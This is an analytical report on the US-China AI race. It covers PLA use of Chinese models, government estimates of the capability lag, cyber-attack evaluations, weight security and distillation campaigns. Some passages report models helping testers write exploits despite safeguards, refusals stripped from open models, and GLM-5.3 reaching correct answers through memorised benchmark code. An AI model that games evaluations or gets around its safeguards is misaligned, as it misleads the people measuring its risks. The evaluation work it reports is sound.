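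The PLA's planned uses for DeepSeek range from office work to combat. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes a unit that wanted it for translation, drafting documents and analysing flight paths. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range that would work with DeepSeek and be capable of "intelligent attack". Recorded Future (2025), a US threat intelligence company, judged that the PLA was probably also using DeepSeek's models for intelligence work.

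McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are under US export controls, to use with fairly small DeepSeek and Qwen models. Sixteen chips are enough to run and adapt such models, but far too few to train a frontier model. The public record therefore suggests that the PLA depends on private companies for its best models, much as the Pentagon does.

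McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing those companies with export controls would also slow the PLA. They are arguing for a policy, and they concede that they cannot tell from their documents how many American chips the PLA uses. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them. Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips, but many of the procurement documents do require domestic technology.

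Chinese military researchers are divided about DeepSeek. Those at the National University of Defense Technology like how little computing power it needs, which could let it run on drones that have lost contact with headquarters. Sceptics point out that R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, is too large for small drones, and that the alternative reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. So the PLA also has to deal with imperfectly aligned models, and some of its experts want much more testing before they trust them.

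### AGI first, or AI everywhere?

The case for the United States to race to AGI is stronger if China is racing too. Chinese leaders may be trying to reach AGI first, or they may mainly want good-enough AI in every factory, office and military unit. The evidence about their aims comes mostly from civilian policy. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, with the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

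Those who think China is racing can point to this goal and to several later statements. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called on officials to attach importance to developing AGI. Two years later Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the whole nation should mobilise to master advanced chips and basic software. Chinese companies are more explicit about pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said the company's goal is AGI, and in 2024 he said the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for it than money. In February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective, and Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years.

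A shortage of chips also makes China's intentions hard to read. A government that wanted AGI but couldn't get enough compute would look much like one content with second-best models. China might also keep its best work secret. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that aren't publicly available, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than it appears.

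Evidence that China is pursuing wide use of AI comes from government directives. In August 2025 the State Council launched the AI Plus programme, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. The programme sets no date for reaching AGI. In the 2025 speech in which he discussed chips, Xi also said that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. Chinese companies responded to the limits on chips by concentrating on open models that are "good enough", and these are now common in Chinese businesses and government services, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

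Most of the leading Chinese developers publish their weights. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how wide adoption of these models leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. By March 2026 developers had built over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. This openness is perhaps the best evidence against a Chinese race for AGI. A government that expected the first AGI to settle its contest with America would have good reason to stop companies from giving away their best models, yet in July 2026 the start-up Moonshot was preparing to let anyone download its new Kimi K3.

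The PLA's purchases fit this reading too. Three of the CSET researchers wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the PLA is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs", as quoted in Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*. It seems to be betting on many small gains. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, gave The Cipher Brief a reason this might work. Once models are good enough, he said, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems. But Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, doubts that the PLA has enough skilled staff and thinks its centralised decision-making could get in the way.

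On balance, the Chinese government seems more interested in wide use of AI than in AGI, though some leading Chinese companies want AGI as well. The same models serve both aims for now, so current intentions don't reliably predict later ones. DW reports that Kimi K3 rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks. If Chinese companies can get that close without a state-led sprint, Beijing could decide to race later and start not far behind. American planners who think Beijing is already racing for AGI may be wrong about that but still have reason to worry about Chinese models.

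### The US intelligence assessment of March 2026

In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and wrote that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. This is one rival's view of another, and the public version of the assessment gives no evidence for it. China's own 2017 plan describes its goal in terms of its rank in the world. "Displacing the United States" is an American phrase for that goal, and a natural reading of it because the United States was ahead.

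According to the assessment, China is driving AI adoption "at scale" at home and abroad, using its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. The section on AI does not mention AGI. In public, at least, the American agencies describe an effort closer to widespread adoption than to a race to build a decisive weapon, though they also think in terms of leadership and "first-mover advantage".

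They also write that Chinese leaders have long believed Washington has a coordinated plan to contain China's rise, and are trying to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI. A government with that belief would want its own chips and models whether or not it expected AGI.

In March 2025, US intelligence agencies said that the PLA would probably use language models to create fake news and imitate people online, according to The News International's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*. Their 2026 assessment gives AI much more prominence but has no meaningful mention of disinformation, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). This omission may reflect politics in Washington more than any change in China, since Defense One notes that the Trump administration has been dismantling government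 efforts against misinformation.

### States without a leading model

Most countries have no company near the frontier. Their armed forces can buy access to foreign models, adapt open-weight ones, or support a developer at home, and many do some of each.

Britain mostly buys its AI instead of building it. In September 2025 its Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google for a secure cloud service that keeps data in the country. The government also runs the AI Security Institute, which tests leading companies' models, sometimes before release, so that ministers know what the best systems can do. Buying can work well in war. Ukraine has no space infrastructure of its own, but the U.S. Intelligence Community credits it with showing that a country can use commercial and allied space services to defend itself against an established space power. But a supplier or its government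 may cut off access, as Washington temporarily did with an Anthropic model in June 2026.

France has prioritized independence from foreign AI suppliers. Its armed forces ministry set up an AI agency in 2024 and in January 2026 announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that trains its own models. The military can run these models on computers under French control, so no foreign company or government can switch them off. But Mistral has far less compute than the leading American AI companies, and its models have generally been weaker, so French forces may have to accept less capable models to keep that control.

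Russia has fewer choices. President Vladimir Putin said in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", but sanctions have since made advanced chips hard for Russia to get, and many of its technology workers left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The state-controlled bank Sberbank develops its own GigaChat models, while another lender, T-Bank, built its model on Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download. There is little public evidence about which language models, if any, Russian forces use. But Defense One reports that American intelligence agencies paid particular attention in 2025 to Russia's pioneering use of AI on the battlefield, especially against drones. Software that recognises drones or vehicles does not need a frontier model, and Russia has had years of war to improve such software.

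## How governments measure a lead

The case for a decisive race starts from the claim that the leader's models are better and that rivals will need time to match them. Since 2026 the US government has expressed this lead in months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is responsible for this measurement and tests Chinese models under the AI Action Plan. As late as December 2025, in its report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI only listed each model's percentage score on each test and concluded that the Chinese model still lagged.

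### From test results to months

CAISI's evaluation of 1 May 2026 covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then. CAISI (2026) used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Averaging the percentages would mislead, since 80 per cent on an easy benchmark can show less ability than 40 per cent on a hard one. CAISI therefore used item response theory, a method from exam design, treating the models as students and the tasks as exam questions.

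Each model has an unknown ability, θ, and each task an unknown difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results, weighting the five areas equally. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI converts ability into points, and every additional 200 points triple the odds.

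OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, each with a margin of 28 points. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the gap of 460 points multiplies them by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds would be 12.5 to 1, which means it would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. On a task that DeepSeek solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 58 per cent of the time. Raw scores usually look closer because benchmarks contain many tasks that both models find easy and some that neither can solve. On FrontierScience, a set of hard science problems, GPT-5.5 got 79 per cent and DeepSeek 74.

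To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an earlier American model with about the same ability as DeepSeek V4 Pro and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. The eight-month lag comes from this match, not from the 460-point gap. American developers had gained roughly 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If that had taken them sixteen months, the same gap in ability would have counted as a sixteen-month lag. So if the leader is speeding up, the gap in ability can grow while the lag stays the same.

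CAISI also draws a trend line for each country through its successive record-holding models, and in May the two lines were moving apart. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that compares models, showed a roughly constant gap, and added that CAISI probably had a political agenda. There are grounds for that suspicion, since CAISI's announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025 quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI publishes its method, and it chose its benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek's results. It also reported a smaller lag two months later, which it presumably would not have done if its aim were to show American dominance.

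### Two governments test hacking skills

That smaller lag was for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, released on 16 June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lag about six months. On a separate scale that CAISI fitted for cyber skills, GLM-5.2 was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model only four months older.

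Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar figure that July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as reverse engineering or breaking into a website. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models four months older, and DeepSeek did about as well as one five months older.

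AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured internally for models released between January and September 2025. It treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has few ranges. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

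The two Chinese models had caught up with American models released in February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 within a week of its release on 16 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached, on average, step 17 of the 32-step attack in The Last Ones, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten runs, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best American models.

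Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a break-in. The ExploitBench test uses 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models averaged 20. When partial progress also counted, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the top American models 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

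The two institutes did not say how many months behind Kimi K3 was. Because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, they could run only a few tests and had to estimate its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. Still, it beat GLM-5.2, which was only a month old, on both tests.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, came much closer. In the company's own results, it scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8 per cent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded from Anthropic's own tests that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3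 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in alarm about freely available rivals, but it gains nothing obvious from reporting that one nearly equals its own model.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.3 and estimated in September that it was around four months behind the leading American systems (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). In October the research group Epoch AI estimated the model's lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). By either estimate, an open-weight model had matched much of April's jump about as quickly as earlier models had matched smaller advances.

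### Estimates of general ability

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index. It estimated early on that frontier open-weight models were, on average, three months behind the best models. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or eight points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Such averages hide a lot of uncertainty about individual models. Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, a score of 151.6, with a plausible range from 148.4 to 159.3. The low end of that range is below GPT-5's score of 150.0, and the high end is above GPT-5.5's score of 158.2. Taken literally, this means Kimi K2.6 could have been more than eight months behind or not behind at all. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because the ranges for the other models are lopsided in the same way, which suggests that much of the doubt is about the scale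 itself and affects every model on it.

The most recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), which uses an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparing models over time. It measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December the leading open-weight model on the index was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 points, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. America's best open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, lagged by 177 days.

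Raschka, a blogger, put the general lag at three months, but that may be a poor guide to how well Kimi K3.1 Pro can hack. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the model's training data because it did not want an open-weight release to advance the frontier of cyber capability. On the company's own cyber test, the model scored 81.0 per cent, while a similar version without these precautions scored 90.5, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Kimi K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor. No government test of it had surfaced by early December, so there was no official estimate of the cyber lag for the best open-weight model in the world.

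### Why the figures differ

| Measured by | Published in 2026 | Follower | Skill | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
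| CAISI, reported by The Straits Times | September | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Barry, for Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |

The size of a measured lead depends a good deal on who chooses the tests. The results in DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. When CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some that are not public, the estimated lag grew to eight months. V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, against 79 per cent for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 60. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found that it scored well below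 even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Public tests can overstate a model's ability because their tasks, or the code they are based on, end up in its training data. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had also seen American closed models use memorised code, so memorisation alone doesn't explain why Chinese models' scores drop further on private tests. PortBench is private and SWE-Bench Verified is public, but they also require different kinds of work, and Chinese models may be worse at the kind PortBench requires. CAISI would need private versions of several public tests to separate the two explanations.

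Lags also vary by skill. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, while a model whose developer filters its training data as Moonshot did could be further behind in cyber than overall. CAISI's formula can't represent such differences on a single scale, because it uses one number for a model's ability at every kind of task. In May that number covered both mathematics, where DeepSeek nearly equalled GPT-5.5, and abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent.

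The size of a measured lead also depends on whether governments compare average scores or results on the hardest tasks. Benchmarks that every good model nearly completes make the gap look small. V4 Pro got 96 or 97 per cent on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, leaving GPT-5.5 little room to do better. Long attacks make the gap look large because small differences in reliability multiply across steps. If the steps of a 32-step attack were independent, a model that completed each one 99 per cent of the time would finish the attack in about 72 per cent of runs, while a model that completed each one 95 per cent of the time would finish in about 19 per cent.

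In tests of breaking into computer networks, the American lead has been larger on the hardest tasks. In a November test by the evaluation company Vals, a DeepSeek model met 73 per cent of the goals in two simulated company networks, while a restricted OpenAI model met 81 per cent. On the harder network, where the attacker had to use one company's systems to get into another's, DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 goals and OpenAI's met 27, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In Irregular's results, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. A planner can go by average scores when judging models for drafting reports, but the hardest tasks are a better guide to whether a model can break into a well-defended network.

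The size of a lead also depends on the date of measurement. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's count. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, though the model had not changed. A follower falls one day further behind every day until its next release, when it seems to catch up all at once. News coverage tends to peak on the day of release, when the gap is smallest.

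The measures also compare slightly different groups. CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, while Epoch AI and Raschka compare closed models with open-weight ones. In 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so the two comparisons have mostly produced similar results. The results would differ more if a Chinese company kept its best model closed or an American company released the weights of its best model.

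Estimates of the lag can differ quite a lot even for a single model. Raschka put Kimi K3 at 95 days behind when its weights came out. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated at least four months and probably six, because he expected the model to do better on benchmarks than in practical use. His estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement, but CAISI's private tests give some support to that expectation. A planner could reasonably assume that in autumn 2026 China was three to seven months behind in general ability, four to seven months behind in cyber, and further behind on the longest and hardest tasks.

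### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these estimates cover only models that developers have released or shown to testers. CAISI can sometimes see more than the public. Its July comparison included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, and it tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. But a company may have a better model that it is still training or has decided to keep private. Raschka notes that private models may have reached the scores he compares before the released ones did.

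Unreleased models don't distort the measured lead if American and Chinese companies hold theirs back for equally long. But if an American company tests a new model for three months before releasing it and a Chinese company tests one for two weeks, the true American lead is two and a half months longer than the measured one. Mowshowitz thinks something like this happened with DeepSeek's R1, which looked further along than it was because the company released it as fast as it could. Release practices change, however. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety tests, and Moonshot's internal comparison shows that it had a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro with stronger hacking skills than the one it published.

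Intelligence agencies may know more about secret models than is public. Outsiders can't tell whether these models make the American lead larger or smaller, though larger seems more likely because American companies have more computing power.

### How officials use the numbers

Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, told senators on 19 May 2026 that staying ahead in chips, power, innovation and capital "gives us this six to 12 month lead", and that it might be possible to extend it. He added that the American lead over China "had increased by a few months" in the latest evaluation from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to The Cipher Brief.

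CAISI's estimate that the American lead was roughly eight months, published less than three weeks earlier, was well within Michael's range. His claim that the lead had grown by a few months is harder to check, because the evaluation described no such rise and CAISI's reports from late 2025 did not give the lag in months. He may have based the claim on the diverging trend lines. By July, the centre's comparison for GLM-5.2 implied a lead of six months overall, the bottom of his range, and four months in cyber. None of the estimates published in 2026 comes near twelve months.

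Michael also told the senators that Chinese companies were copying American models through distillation, which means training on their outputs. This may be one reason the gap narrowed. He wanted the government to protect the lead. Two months later, after Kimi K3's release, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that Chinese progress meant America must not slow its developers with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Officials can thus cite a comfortable lead as proof that their policy works and a shrinking lead as a reason to do more of it. Axios went further than any official and announced that China had "just erased America's AI lead". It relied on one leaderboard where users vote for the answers they prefer. A week later, the joint British and American test found Kimi K3 well behind.

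A six-month lead is also short by the Pentagon's own standards. The department took about six months to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil after announcing that it would.

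## How a rival obtains the same capability

A developer that is a few months behind can train its own model, imitate the leader's, steal the leader's weights or download a model that someone has released. Most developers in this position combine at least two of these methods. A government protecting a lead still has to consider each of them, because a rival can download a released model however well data centres are guarded, and can do its own research even if foreign customers are shut out.

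### Downloading a released model

Anyone with an internet connection can copy an open-weight model within hours or days, run it without its developer knowing, retrain it on their own data and remove its refusals. But the largest models need a lot of hardware to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to Mowshowitz. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Even at half a byte per parameter, they would not have fitted on the sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory asked for in 2025.

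A developer can stop publishing open models, but it cannot recall the copies already in circulation. AISI warns that the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping the British and American testers write exploits. Even so, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the US government's review process exempts open models. An executive briefed on the policy told the paper that the exemption made no sense, since open models can be just as dangerous.

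Openly released American models once helped China a good deal. In November 2023, the eight-month-old start-up 01.AI topped a ranking of open models. Its system used some of the technology in Meta's LLaMA, according to The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*. The company's founder, Lee Kai-Fu, said it had trained the system from scratch on its own data. When OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, Chinese programmers mostly turned to Meta's models. A year later they had strong Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, as Tobin reported in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*.

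The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and anyone can study them, including American companies. China can't reach the American frontier by studying open models, because the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Open models matter much more to countries and groups with no strong model of their own. But these countries and groups depend on developers continuing to release models openly, and companies change their minds about openness. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Alibaba has recently shown signs of favouring closed releases.

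### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets as much as if the developer had published them, and can also steal unreleased models. The usual standard for judging a company's defenses against such theft is RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote it, the report describes 38 distinct kinds of attack and defines five security levels, for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states.

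A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker explained that level 3 is meant to hold against crime syndicates and insiders, and that level 5 is for a developer that is a state's priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes level 5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" attackers with expertise years ahead of anything public. The first version of the standard appeared in May 2026, two years after RAND's report.

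Companies don't publish their ratings, so the estimates come from outsiders. The FAR.AI speaker put most frontier developers between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, published after April 2026, puts them at roughly level 3. If that is right, a foreign intelligence service that tried hard enough could probably get in. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends raising protection from level 2 to about level 4 as models become more capable, but AI Lab Watch found no details that would make the plans credible. An article in the online national security magazine War on the Rocks points out that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve in months.

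In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026 unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, on the day Anthropic launched its limited release. Neither case is publicly known to have involved stolen weights. But that is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a model, since a state that had would have good reason to keep quiet.

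A thief also needs chips to run the model. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is about as large as Claude Opus could be, and near the smallest size possible for Mythos. Running one copy of a model like Mythos would therefore take dozens of advanced chips, and serving a whole army would take far more. China has enough chips to run a stolen model, but perhaps not enough to use it as widely as its owner could. American companies also replace their best models every few months, so a thief would have to repeatedly steal new ones to keep up.

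### How distillation works

A developer can distill a stronger model without breaking into its owner's systems. It sends the model many questions, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to predict the rest piece by piece. In the original 2015 technique, the student model learned to match the teacher's full probabilities for what comes next, which carry more information than a single answer. Closed models don't reveal these probabilities, so in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, prefers to call today's practice training on synthetic data. The most useful answers include the reasoning behind them, which leading companies now usually hide.

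The price of distillation can be misleading because the student has to be a decent model already. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent about $600 training Meta's finished Llama model on answers from an OpenAI model, and the result followed instructions well. That $600 came on top of the $82,000 it had cost to train Llama. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) contrasts the two figures but wrongly describes Llama as the teacher rather than the student.

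A student model can quickly learn the form of a good answer or how to use a software tool, and a teacher's examples are especially helpful when a developer moves into a new subject. But small students fall much further behind their teacher on hard problems. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller Qwen models trained on its outputs. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84 per cent on a standard set of mathematics problems, against R1's 97 per cent. On a harder mathematics competition, it scored 29 per cent against R1's 80 per cent. A much larger student, with 32 billion parameters, scored 73 per cent on the harder test.

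The best models also learn a great deal through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its own successes and failures. In GRPO, a version of this that DeepSeek developed, the model makes several attempts at each problem. Attempt i, with score r_i, gets the weight

A_i = (r_i − m) / s,

where m is the average score of the attempts at that problem and s is their standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive weight more likely and those with a negative weight less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the right attempts get a weight of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all have the average score and the model learns nothing.

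A teacher model helps when a student model rarely succeeds on its own. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 0.8 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. If studying a teacher's answers raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 57 per cent, and the model can start learning from its own work. The rest of the training uses the student's own attempts, which a follower can't get from someone else's model, and generating them takes most of the compute.

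A model's safeguards may also limit what another model can learn from its outputs. The Decoder suggests that this explains why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly at writing exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set built from Claude's outputs would contain few answers to them. The explanation doesn't fit Z.ai, another company that US agencies accuse of distilling Claude. Its GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, and GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at exploits. A developer can apparently build the skill without another model's outputs to demonstrate it.

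### The evidence of distillation by Chinese companies

The most detailed company figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The companies concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google also reported similar activity in February, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

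Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. That could noticeably improve a model, since the comparable training set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies wrote that campaigns since late 2024 were "the core" of how the six companies develop AI, and accused the companies of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call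 Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory offers no direct evidence that Beijing directed the campaigns.

According to SecureWorld's account, DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 with the help of several American models, including GPT-5. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 did not come out until that August. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, in which case their claim would do little to explain the company's original breakthrough.

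The agencies also accuse Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out about five weeks after Fable 5. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks five weeks was too little time for Fable 5 to have had any effect. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 probably learned from Fable 5, though he calls distillation "nothing close to the whole story" and gives much of the credit to the model's size.

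The advisory asks American companies to detect these campaigns, share information about them, and give suspected distillers less useful answers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### The Chinese defence, and how much distillation explains

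A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the advisory's allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private talks with US Commerce Department officials in Chengdu in July. They said that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no firm commitments, according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV published in November as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

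Distillation is legal and common, and American companies routinely use it on their own models. The American complaint about rivals' distillation is that it involves fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. American companies are in a weak position to complain about copying, because authors, artists and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work.

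Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. Government documents encourage this technique, called distillation, as a way to get cheap AI into factories, but do not tell companies to distil American models. Some Chinese developers have asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its answers.

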